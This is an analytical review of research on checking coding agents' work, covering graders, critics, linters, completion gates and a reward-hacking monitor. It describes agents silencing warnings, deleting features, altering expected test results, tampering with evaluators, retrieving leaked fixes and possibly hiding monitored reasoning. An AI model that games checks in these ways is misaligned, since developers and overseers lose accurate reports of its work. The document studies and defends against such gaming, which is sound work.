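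A model may give its own work high marks because the work is better, so high marks alone don't show bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a grader's scores with an independent judgement of quality. For code, tests can provide that judgement, as they do in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025).

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had models choose between their own short Python solution and another model's, with authorship hidden. A model that had written neither judged the same pairs for comparison. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred its own work, choosing its solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the neutral judge, chose Haiku's solution 63.4% of the time, so Haiku's self-preference was 11.8 percentage points. GPT-5 showed almost no self-preference.

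Haiku seems to have preferred documented code rather than its own code as such. It usually documents its solutions, while DeepSeek usually doesn't. When Haiku judged other models' solutions, it also tended to choose the documented one, and it didn't favor its own code over Gemini's, which is also documented. Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, documentation and type labels from the solutions and gave the variables neutral names. The programs still passed the same tests, but Haiku's preference disappeared.

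A team could do the same before grading, but the grader then couldn't judge the documentation's quality. The solutions averaged only 7–20 lines, and most of the models were small or fast versions, so self-preference may be stronger elsewhere. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied medical answers and found that all eight graders favoured their own model's work, ranking it on average 1.22 places higher than the other graders did.

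### One model family as writer and reviewer

A model reviewing code may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make when writing code, even if it has no preference for its own work. If a writer and a reviewer each miss 20% of bugs independently, 4% of bugs get past both. If they always miss the same bugs, 20% get past both and the review adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are close to the second case because they share training data and methods. It also argues that a reviewer without an external specification can only check the code against itself.

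In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then returned a final program without being able to run anything.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
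| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so a model can find some of its own mistakes. Claude improved the same drafts somewhat more, which fits the idea that a model tends to miss the same mistakes when reviewing as when writing, but Claude was also better at programming. That difference in ability could also explain why GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts worse. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working solution with a different method that failed. For these two models, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it came from a different model family.

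The prompt may have encouraged such damage, because the reviewer always had to produce a complete program, even when the draft needed no changes. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to change the draft. Some of the gains are also less impressive than they look. One of Claude's "fixes" only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading GPT-5.5's program.

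The number of problems a second model finds also doesn't show whether using a different model family helped. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a review in which models from two families reported different problems in the same change, but notes that the same model might also have reported different problems on a second run. It cites another experiment, on approving risky proposals, in which giving reviewers independent sources of evidence had an effect of 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for using different models. If this result applies to code review, a developer might gain more by giving the reviewer new evidence, such as the original request or the results of running the program, than by switching to another company's model.

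## Pattern rules such as regex filters, exact matching and linters

A pattern rule checks text or code for a fixed form. A regex matches a sequence of characters, an exact-match grader compares an answer with a stored one, and a linter looks for suspicious structures in code. None of them runs the code or accounts for why someone wrote it, so two programs that do the same thing can get different results.

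*CUA-Gym* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks for agents that operate computers, uses pattern rules to check its own graders. A model writes the code that scores each task. In early prototypes, one grader gave points if a spreadsheet existed at the right path, so an empty file would have earned them. Another set a variable called `chart_verified` to true, then awarded points because it was true. A scan now rejects code that matches either pattern and reports which pattern matched, so the model can write a real check.

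### Ten changes to the date parser

Those bad graders had a recognisable form, but special cases written for a test often don't. Suppose the developer on the date-parser job wants to block them with this regex, in which `\d` stands for any digit:

`== "\d\d/\d\d/\d{4}"`

The rule flags any line that compares a value with a quoted date, such as `if text == "03/04/2026"`. The table shows the rule's results on ten invented changes, four that special-case the test dates and six that are legitimate.

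| Change | Special case? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| `if` line for 03/04/2026 | Yes | Yes |
| `if` line for 25/12/2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Lookup table that stores the answer for each test date | Yes | No |
| `if` line that compares day, month and year separately | Yes | No |
| `if` line for 00/00/0000, which an older billing system writes when there is no date | No | Yes |
| New test that expects the text "03/04/2026" | No | Yes |
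| Four others: country setting, stray spaces, error message, help page | No | No |

The regex passes two of the four special cases and flags two of the six honest changes, so its false acceptance rate is 50% and its false rejection rate is 33%. Honest changes make up 60% of all the changes and 67% of those that pass, so the developer learns very little from a pass.

A flag would be even weaker evidence of a special case in ordinary work, where special cases are rarer. If 20 of 1,000 changes contained a special case and the error rates stayed the same, the regex would flag 10 of those 20 and about 327 of the 980 honest changes.

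The developer could improve the pattern by matching any quoted date outside the test folder, which would catch the lookup table without flagging the new test. But the pattern would still flag the placeholder 00/00/0000, as well as a legitimate table of bank holidays. The placeholder and the special case have the same form and differ only in the date's purpose.

Running the code can separate them. In *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, the auditor looks for `if` chains built around the exact test inputs, then changes an input slightly and runs the code again. Here the auditor could try 05/04/2026. A parser that had only stored the test dates would return 4 May, while one with a legitimate placeholder would correctly return 5 April. This takes more work than a text search, and the auditor has to know the right answer for the new input.

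### What pattern rules do well

Anthropic describes code-based graders, including string matching and linters, as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. A regex gives the same result on the same file every time, and when the result is wrong, the developer can see which line matched. An agent also can't change the result by arguing, as it can with a model grader, so a rule against editing test files applies whatever reason the agent gives.

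Pattern rules are also useful for choosing what to examine more closely, because they cost little to run. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) used regexes to search about 39,000 pull requests for ones that changed data types, since having a model read them all would have cost too much. The regexes cut the number to 1,738, and models then reduced it to 814. On a sample labelled by hand, the regexes found 85% of the relevant pull requests. They also raised many false alarms, which did little harm because the models reviewed them afterwards, but the models never saw the relevant pull requests that the regexes missed.

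Pattern rules work best when the developer cares about the form of the code itself. For example, if the developer wants no file in one folder to import code from another folder, a rule that looks for those imports checks almost exactly what the developer wants.

### Right answers in the wrong format

Exact-match graders often fail correct answers because of how the agent wrote them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data. According to Anthropic, a researcher then found several faults, including a grader that penalised the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After the faults were fixed and the model moved to a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%.

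Most of that increase came from the scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's makers, reports that moving Opus 4.5 from their own scaffold to Claude Code raised its score from 42% to 78%, and that repairing the benchmark raised it to 95%. For the repairs, they marked the model's answers to eight tasks correct by hand and removed one task that depended on a dataset no longer online. Switching to Claude Code didn't help every model. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the old scaffold and 42% with Claude Code.

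The makers had tried to allow for small differences. They ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three runs, the standard formula gives roughly

mean ± 5s

where s is the standard deviation of the results. If all three runs give exactly the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. A rule meant to tolerate small differences then becomes an exact match, and a difference in the last decimal place fails.

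These errors were hard to notice when the makers built the benchmark because the best agents scored only about 20%. Suppose a grader rejects one correct answer in five. If an agent solves 20 tasks out of 100, the grader marks 84 as failures, but only 4 of those answers are correct. If a better agent solves 95, the grader marks 24 as failures, and 19 of those answers are correct. So reading the failures by hand becomes much more worthwhile as agents improve.

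A rule can also set the wrong threshold. Anthropic describes tasks in METR's benchmark where agents were told to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. Models that followed the instruction failed, while those that ignored it and kept going did better. Other rules pass work that should fail. According to the CORE-Bench team, the benchmark TauBench counted empty responses as successes.

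Developers can avoid many false rejections by stating the required format in the task, or by having the grader convert the submitted and expected answers to numbers and allow for rounding. If the tolerance is too wide, though, the grader will accept wrong answers.

### Silencing a warning

When an agent has to clear warnings from a linter or type checker before it can finish, it can fix the fault, but it can often silence the warning instead. (A type checker reports code that uses a value in a way its type doesn't allow, such as treating text as a date.) Most linters let programmers suppress a warning on one line by adding a comment. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, giving a value the type `any` turns off most checks on it.

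We lack good counts of how often agents silence a warning instead of fixing its cause. Counting this would require knowing which warnings an agent met, what it did about each one, and whether any suppression was justified, but the finished pull request often shows only the suppression.

The closest figures come from Lee and colleagues, who compared 545 agent-written pull requests with 269 human-written ones. Agents added the `any` type 2.16 times per pull request on average, compared with 0.24 for humans. Because these averages are per pull request, larger changes by agents could explain part of the difference. Cursor added about 2.5 uses of `any` for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. The results fit the researchers' expectation that agents would use the type system to get around checks, but a programmer may also choose `any` because the data could be of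 any type.

Suppressing a warning can be the right decision. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that suppresses warnings it judges to be false alarms and repairs the rest. *AgenticTyper* (2026), which adds type information to old projects, has agents suppress errors they can't fix without changing what the program does and mark real bugs for a person to review. Teams also suppress existing warnings so they can apply a new rule to new code straight away. ESLint, a JavaScript linter, announced a feature for this in *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025).

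Human programmers also suppress warnings instead of fixing the underlying problems. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) found that false alarms accounted for only a minor share of the suppressions they studied, and that many suppressions left problems for later. A fair study of agents would have to compare them with people who faced the same warnings.

The wording of a warning may affect how an agent responds. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a programmer describes building one application with ESLint and customised warning messages. The messages let the agent suppress a warning if it gave a reason, or slightly raise a limit such as maximum file length. One rule limits how many branches a function can have. The agent often raised that limit, but it suggested good ways to simplify the code when the programmer pressed it. The programmer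 later found that this was the only rule without a custom message saying that raising the limit should be a rare exception. This is one person's experience, but other teams could try it with little effort.

The same programmer found it useful to start reviewing the agent's code where it had suppressed warnings or raised limits. A team can also forbid some suppressions. The programmer Dan Abramov describes a lint rule that flags attempts to suppress certain other rules, and says a similar one was very useful at Facebook. Such a rule blocks the easiest way to silence a warning, even when the warning is a false alarm.

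### Deleting the code that caused the warning

An agent can also clear a warning by deleting the code that triggered it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests, each of which added a small feature to an open-source project. Agents either reviewed the changes alone or received findings from CodeAssure, a checker that Wynter's company sells. In some runs, CodeAssure also reported when the agent had removed a file that the pull request added.

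| Runs out of 125 in which the agent removed the feature | Alone | Findings only | Findings and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The agents often deleted features even when they worked alone, so the checker's findings didn't cause the habit. The findings seem to have reduced it for Fable. A simple rule about missing files prevented most of the remaining deletions, which is strong evidence that a pattern rule can help when it targets a known shortcut.

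The rule protects only the file, but the developer wants to keep the feature. With the deletion check on, Wynter's scoring program counted 70 Python runs as repaired. A later inspection found that in 8 of them the agent had kept the file but removed the behaviour the pull request had added.

### Qwen's list of suspicious behaviour

A pattern rule that affects training is more exposed to gaming, because the model changes in response to it. For example, *The Verification Horizon* describes a Qwen monitor that reduced the reward for runs that showed suspicious behaviour. The monitor uses a list in which each entry specifies the evidence to look for, the risk that the answer has leaked, and how to respond.

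Qwen had already removed later project history from the tasks and cut off the network where a task didn't need it. In the team's review, about 60% of all runs passed. The pass rate was 72% for runs that retrieved a solution, which made up only 4.3% of the total, and 41% for runs that tampered with the evaluation software. Tampering may still have helped, since agents may tamper mainly when they are stuck, but retrieval was more clearly a shortcut that still worked.

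The team kept adding to the list during training because a fixed list would soon have gone out of date. It prioritised runs that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor when looking for new shortcuts, and added the shortcuts that recurred.

The table compares models trained without and with the monitor. A "clean" pass is one that didn't trigger it.

| Share of runs, without / with the monitor | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
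|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% / 64.98% | 41.35% / 0.70% | 77.8% / 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% / 66.33% | 23.76% / 0.84% | 74.5% / 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43% / 50.27% | 20.61% / 0.13% | 54.0% / 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% / 60.53% | 28.57% / 0.56% | 68.8% / 61.1% |

Total passes fell on all three benchmarks, as we would expect if the monitored model had given up shortcuts on some tasks it couldn't solve honestly. Without the monitor, clean passes dropped sharply late in training, even when the overall pass rate stayed high.

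Clean passes rose because far more runs went unflagged, not because unflagged runs succeeded more often. Among unflagged runs, 65% passed without monitored training and 61% passed with it. The monitored model may still be just as capable. If agents mostly look for shortcuts on hard tasks, the unmonitored model's unflagged runs would include a larger share of easy tasks, which would raise their pass rate.

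### How much gaming remained?

The same monitor guided the training and determined what counted as "clean", so the 0.56% leaves out any gaming it missed. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) found that penalising a monitored signal can teach a model to hide it. There is no direct evidence that this happened to Qwen's model, but the published figures can't rule it out. The monitor may also have flagged some legitimate work, such as looking at a project's history to understand old code, in which case the original 28.57% is too high.

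Testing a monitor on old runs doesn't reliably show how well it will work during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that accuracy before training was a poor guide to this. They could measure it in their coding experiments because they had built the loophole themselves and could identify every run that used it, whether or not the monitor flagged it.

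Qwen's tasks come from real projects, so nobody has a complete list of the loopholes. The best substitute for measuring retrieval directly would be to run both finished models on new tasks whose fixes don't exist anywhere the agent can reach. Sealing off old tasks, as Jain describes at Cursor, would be nearly as good. If the monitored model's clean passes didn't depend on retrieved fixes, its score should fall much less than the unmonitored model's. New held-out tests could then check for code that passes only the visible tests.

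People who hadn't seen the monitor's verdicts could also read a random sample of complete runs from the end of training. The sample would have to be large, and it should include failed runs, since Gabor and colleagues found that agents sometimes game tests without passing them all. If the readers found no gaming in 300 clean passes, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate among clean passes was below 1%. But 1% of Qwen's clean passes is about 0.6% of all runs, so undetected gaming could still be as common as the gaming the monitor reported.

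## Reminders, completion gates and independent review compared

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell University and Alibaba, is the most direct experimental comparison so far of when to check an agent's work and who should check it. The researchers tested 17 designs with seven coding models, all from Chinese companies, on tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. They also had people compare the results of 18 visual tasks, such as a playable Breakout game. The designs fall into four layers.

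Initial instructions tell the agent at the outset to run its finished work, read the real output and fix whatever is wrong.

Reminders are instructions, given while the agent works, to run what it has changed before continuing. They come either after each edit or on every third turn after the first edit, up to four times. Without reminders, agents on Terminal-Bench ran a recognisable check before the next edit after only 6–14% of editing turns. When a reminder followed each edit as a user message, they ran one within two turns 58–72% of the time.

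A completion gate sends the agent one message when it first tries to stop, then accepts its next attempt. The message is either a request to reread the changes or run them again, or a statement that the work has failed verification.

Independent review adds a critic, which was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus in every case. In two of the four designs, the critic receives the full record of the run as well as the changes. It lists the task's requirements, tests each one by running the work, and either approves the work or reports specific defects. If it reports defects, the agent gets one chance to fix them, and the scaffold accepts the result without a second review.

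### Gains and costs

The table compares each design's average over the seven models with the average for the same agents without added checking. Gains are in percentage points. Costs include the critic and any repairs, and are multiples of the cost without added checking. The last column gives the share of visual comparisons a design won minus the share it lost.

| Layer (number of coding designs) | Terminal-Bench: gain | Cost | SWE-bench Verified: gain | Cost | Visual tasks |
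|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2) | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 | −3.2 |
| Reminders (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 | −3.2 |
| Gates that ask for a recheck (5) | +0.7 to +4.8 | 1.13 for the early version | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.20 for the early version | +2.7 |
| Gates that reject the work (3) | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 | not tested |
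| Independent review (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 | +13.2 to +23.8 |

Review improved scores the most on Terminal-Bench and cost much less than rejection. On SWE-bench Verified, the best review design and the best gate improved scores by about the same amount, but review added almost nothing to the cost. Zhang and colleagues recommend review by a cheap critic and advise against having agents recheck their own work at the end.

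Part of the saving comes from the choice of critic. Qwen3.7-Plus costs about a sixth as much as Qwen3.7-Max per input token and less than a quarter as much per output token. But it costs more than DeepSeek V4-Flash, the cheapest of the coding models, so review would probably add a larger percentage to the bill of a team using V4-Flash.

Reminders seem to improve coding agents' results while reducing their output. Agents that received them produced 14–25% less output on Terminal-Bench and 7–10% less on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because they found mistakes before building on them. But the gains depended on how the scaffold delivered the message. When Zhang and colleagues sent the after-edit reminder as a user message instead of a system message, its gain rose from 3.5 to 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench but fell from 3.6 to −0.3 on SWE-bench Verified.

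Giving the critic the full record of the run raised the critic's cost by 29–43%. The full record seems to have helped on Terminal-Bench, but results were mixed on SWE-bench Verified and worse on the visual tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the critic only the task and the changes by default.

### A gate that never looks at the work

The rejection gates sent every agent a message that "an automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete," although no such pass had taken place. Unassisted agents solved 71% of the SWE-bench tasks, so most of the agents that received this message on that benchmark had probably finished correctly.

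After the rejection message, the median run on Terminal-Bench continued for another 12–19 steps, depending on the model, and 86–96% of runs went on to change files. A gate that asked agents to inspect their changes led to only 4–6 more steps. Average accuracy rose on both benchmarks, so the extra work after a rejection evidently fixed more than it broke. But the message contained nothing about what might be wrong, so agents had to search everywhere, which helps explain the cost.

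*PaperAnchor* (2026) found no such benefit from unexplained refusals. Its agents revised 24 research papers containing 138 planted errors, mostly in reported numbers that software could recompute. Refusing edits at random left about as many errors as having no check. When the scaffold recomputed the numbers and returned the right values, the agents left none of the planted errors, and a message after the edit worked as well as blocking it. A coding agent that has to keep going can rerun its program and see it fail, but an agent rereading a paper may not notice a wrong number.

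Many runs hit the time limit before the agent tried to finish, so the gate never acted. DeepSeek V4-Pro reached one of the rejection gates in only 57% of its Terminal-Bench runs, and Kimi-K2.7-Code in 52%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that triggered after 80% of the time had passed if the agent was still working. This raised DeepSeek V4-Pro's gain from 3.6 points to 17.9 and Kimi's result from a 4.8-point loss to zero.

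### Which models got worse

The averages hide large differences between models. This table gives each model's lowest and highest change, in percentage points, across the eight gates and the four review designs.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: gates | Terminal-Bench: review | SWE-bench: gates | SWE-bench: review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +3.6 to +15.5 | +10.7 to +19.0 | −5.7 to +4.6 | −1.1 to +4.6 |
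| Qwen3.8-Max | +4.0 to +13.3 | +6.7 to +13.3 | −6.9 to +4.6 | +2.3 to +5.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | −3.6 to +3.6 | 0.0 to +9.5 | −2.3 to +13.8 | −3.4 to +5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +3.6 to +17.9 | 0.0 to +14.3 | −9.2 to +5.7 | 0.0 to +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | −10.7 to +6.0 | 0.0 to +7.1 | 0.0 to +10.3 | −3.4 to +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −7.1 to +1.2 | −1.2 to +8.3 | −6.9 to +5.7 | +13.8 to +20.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −2.4 to +7.1 | +5.4 to +11.9 | +2.3 to +12.6 | +6.9 to +13.8 |

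There are twice as many gate designs as review designs, so the range of results for gates would be wider by chance alone. Comparing how often each type made a model worse avoids this problem. Gates did so in 27 of 112 combinations of design, model and benchmark (24%), and review did so in 5 of 56 (9%).

Much of review's success on SWE-bench Verified comes from one model, Kimi, which gained at least 13.8 points from every review design. The other six models gain an average of 1.9 to 4.8 points from review and 4.8 to 6.7 from the rejection gates. Review still costs far less than rejection, but it is reliably more accurate only on Terminal-Bench.

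One model also raised the average on the visual tasks. For Qwen3.8-Max, the net preference for review was between +71 and +92, while no other model's exceeded +28. Leaving it out reduces the average from 13–24 points to roughly 4–13. Reviewing only the changes still helped all seven models, including when the critic had to look at the rendered result. Reviewing the full record made the visual work of one or two models worse.

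### When checking breaks the work

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to set up a Git server that publishes two branches of a project, `main` and `dev`, as web pages. The task shows how an agent can damage finished work by testing it.

When Qwen3.7-Max was instructed at the start to run its work, it checked the pages and then deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This also deleted the script that published new pages. The agent rebuilt both, but its server failed the final tests. The same model passed when it wasn't given the instruction.

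Kimi had a working server when a completion gate prompted it to recheck. Kimi then wrote a test that added lines such as "unique main" to the pages and pushed them to the live branches. The test content was still there when Kimi finished, and the server failed. In the unassisted run, Kimi also tested with other content but restored the required text before stopping.

The instruction and the gate both told the agent to test the work as a user would, but neither told it to restore the original state afterwards. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) recommends that agents run destructive checks on a copy, or with temporary files and branches, and inspect the final result again after any check that could have changed it. The critic in Zhang and colleagues' study similarly had to keep its test files in a temporary folder, but it worked in the agent's live environment, so a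 careless test could still have done damage.

A check's findings can also do harm. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a reviewer and a second critic discussed an agent's plans and code before the agent made changes. On one issue from the astronomy library Astropy, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, which was unrelated to the request. The critic did not reject the question. The agent then added a new `read()` method and removed an existing setting, and its patch failed. Without review, the agent had written a smaller patch that passed.

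Perhaps more often, a poor check does no damage but gives the agent false confidence. After a reminder, Kimi confirmed that a document compiled without overlong lines, but it had made the lines fit by using words that weren't on the task's list of permitted synonyms. DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its faster database query returned the same output as the original, but the query took 0.82 seconds and the limit was about 0.64.

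### What the critics found

In another Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to write a regex that finds dates in log lines that also contain an IP address. Working alone, MiniMax-M2.5 assumed in both its regex and its own tests that the address would come before the date. When a few of those tests failed for other reasons, it changed the expected results. All 39 tests then passed and it declared the work finished, but it failed the hidden tests.

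With review, MiniMax made the same mistake, but the critic tried a line with the date before the IP address, "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and found that the regex missed it. The agent received that counterexample, debugged the regex and passed.

The critic found a subtler fault when Qwen3.7-Max translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. The agent had compared the two versions on valid and invalid transactions and found no difference. The critic tried a purchase that cost more than the buyer had. The COBOL field had no room for a sign and stored only the digits of the negative balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign as well, and the extra character broke the fixed-width record. The agent reproduced the fault, corrected the number format and passed.

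Neither success proves that the agent needed a second model. In a different run, a rejection gate led MiniMax to find the same regex fault, after 26 more tests had all passed. A correct finding also doesn't always lead to a repair. On a task about cancelling programs that run in parallel, the critic found that GLM-5.2's code didn't finish cleaning up after a cancellation, but the agent ran out of time before fixing it. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

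### More rounds or more critics

Zhang and colleagues then tried two ways of adding review on Terminal-Bench. The first added more rounds, in which the critic inspected each repaired version and saw its own earlier findings. The second added more critics, who inspected the same version without seeing one another's reports, and any objection sent the work back once.

| Review | Accuracy | Total cost per run |
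|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

Unassisted agents solved 56.8% of the tasks in this comparison, so the first review improved results more than all the later ones combined. Using four critics worked about as well as running four rounds and cost 19% less, because the agent had to restart its work after each round. The critics cost about $0.14 per run either way. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

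The differences among the larger settings are too small to rank them. Four rounds scored half a percentage point higher than two, or about three runs out of nearly 600. What the critic reads may matter as much as how often it reviews, since a different design, with one review by a critic that saw the full record, reached 64.6%.

### How far to trust the comparison

The study used 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task. Variation between runs gives each average gain a standard error of up to about three points. The better review designs' gains of 8–9 points on Terminal-Bench are therefore hard to attribute to chance, but most of the gains from instructions and reminders could be due to chance.

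Each design also shares its unassisted comparison runs with most of the others. If the agents in those runs had bad luck, all the gains would look too large. This may have happened on Terminal-Bench, where all 17 designs showed an average gain, including a gate that only prompted agents to reread their changes. The difference between review and the gates is more reliable because it barely depends on the unassisted runs.

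The tasks weren't a random sample either. Zhang and colleagues chose a mix of easy, intermediate and hard ones, partly based on how unassisted agents had done. This makes changes easier to see, but a team whose agents nearly always succeed or nearly always fail should expect smaller gains.

A larger problem is that the critic had much better instructions than the agents that checked themselves. Its prompt explained how to build a checklist, told it to work out the right answers independently, and listed common blind spots such as unusual inputs, while the agents got a short paragraph at most. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from using a separate critic and how much from a better procedure. A fair test of independence would give the agents the critic's full prompt, and would also try critics other than Qwen3.7-Plus.

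The coding tasks were still scored by hidden tests, and METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. A critic that tests every requirement might catch some of the faults that maintainers object to, or it might encourage longer, more defensive code that they like even less. The visual comparisons avoid this problem because people used the finished products and rated them. The raters worked for the company, but this matters less because they didn't know which design had made each product.

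### What a separate critic adds

Researchers doubted self-checking long before agents had completion gates. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

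Earlier papers reported gains from the same methods, but their scaffolds used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model never had the chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers in the same way, GPT-4's mathematics score rose to 97.5%. The models could sometimes fix wrong answers but couldn't identify which answers were wrong.

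Those models were much weaker than today's and couldn't run anything. Coding agents can get new evidence by running their work, which is probably why even a false rejection improved average accuracy in 2026. But agents still choose what to run. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built features in stages. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the hidden tests also passed only 52.7% of the time. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models have this weakness too. An agent that has misread the task will often write tests with the same misreading, as MiniMax did with the regex.

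A fresh start may help a little with this. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 open models the same mistakes either as the user's words or as the beginning of their own answer. A model that recovered from 80 out of 100 mistakes presented as the user's would typically recover from only about 28 presented as its own. Adding "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference, so the models had the knowledge but weren't using it. But when models had made real mistakes and left them uncorrected, presenting those mistakes as the user's led to a correction only 4–11% of the time. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) likewise found that review in a new session beat a second review in the original session, but wasn't significantly better than a single review there.

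So separation alone probably explains only a small part of the gain. Evidence and a good procedure seem to matter more. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five benchmarks, mostly of office work, with reviewers that used the same model as the agent. The reviewer chose the best of ten attempts. Letting it inspect the source files and run checks improved the average score by about two points over a single attempt. Adding a procedure and a library of known failure types doubled that gain, and letting the reviewer repair the chosen attempt raised it to more than six points. Producing ten attempts takes far more compute than the single review in Zhang and colleagues' study, but the results show that a useful reviewer can use the same model as the agent.

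Another advantage of a critic over a gate is that it can approve good work and leave it alone. This helps only if the critic objects mainly to faulty work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones and made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. Self-review did little damage only because the model usually ignored its own false objections, returning the same correct answer in 15 of 18 cases. Reviewers that only read the code also often reject correct programs. In Qiu and Gill's experiment on 105 programming problems, a single reviewer of this kind left the pass rate at 77%. Adding a critic of the review raised it to 87%, so running the code isn't the only way to improve a reviewer's judgement.

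An engineer at Anthropic who built a scaffold for creating whole applications reports that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. The separate evaluator was also lenient at first: it would find a real problem, then reason its way to approving the work anyway. Several rounds of prompt changes made it more sceptical, which was much easier than making the original agent critical of its own work. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks the model could now do reliably alone, though it still helped with harder parts. If an agent already gets 97% of its tasks right, even a perfect critic can add only three percentage points, and each false objection may lead the agent to change something that works.

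## Whether several checks together reduce errors

A developer whose tests miss too many faults can add a linter, a model reviewer and a completion gate. The usual argument for adding checks is that if three checks each miss 30% of faults, and their misses are independent, only 2.7% of faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three.

But suppose that 20% of faults are invisible to every check, perhaps because nobody wrote down the requirement they break. Each check still misses 30% of all faults, which is the invisible 20% plus one in eight of the rest. Three checks together now miss 20.2%, and adding more checks of the same kind can't bring that below 20%.

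| Number of checks | Faults missed if misses are independent | Faults missed if 20% are invisible to all | Good work blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% | 41% |

The last column assumes that each check independently rejects 10% of good work and that a single rejection blocks it. If the checks all reject the same good work, the loss stays at 10%.

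On the hard task from the retry calculation, where one attempt in ten is correct, an attempt that passes one of these checks is correct 25% of the time. Passing three raises that to 75% if the checks are independent, but only to 29% with the shared 20%. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework of safeguards for generative AI, states more generally that extra layers can't guarantee a miss rate below the probability of a common cause that weakens them all.

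### What remains after every check passes

The faults left in finished work are a skewed sample of the ones the agent made. Suppose 1,000 faults reach the three checks and 200 are invisible to all of them. The checks catch all but one or two of the other 800. If the agent repairs everything they catch, about 202 faults remain, and 99% of them are invisible to all three checks. A fourth check with the same blind spot might have caught 70% of the original faults, but it would find almost none of the remaining ones.

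A repair can also replace a fault with an invisible one, which no check detects. If one repair in twenty does this, the 800 repairs add about 40 invisible faults to the 200 already there. The developer needs another source of information, such as a customer's complaint, to find them.

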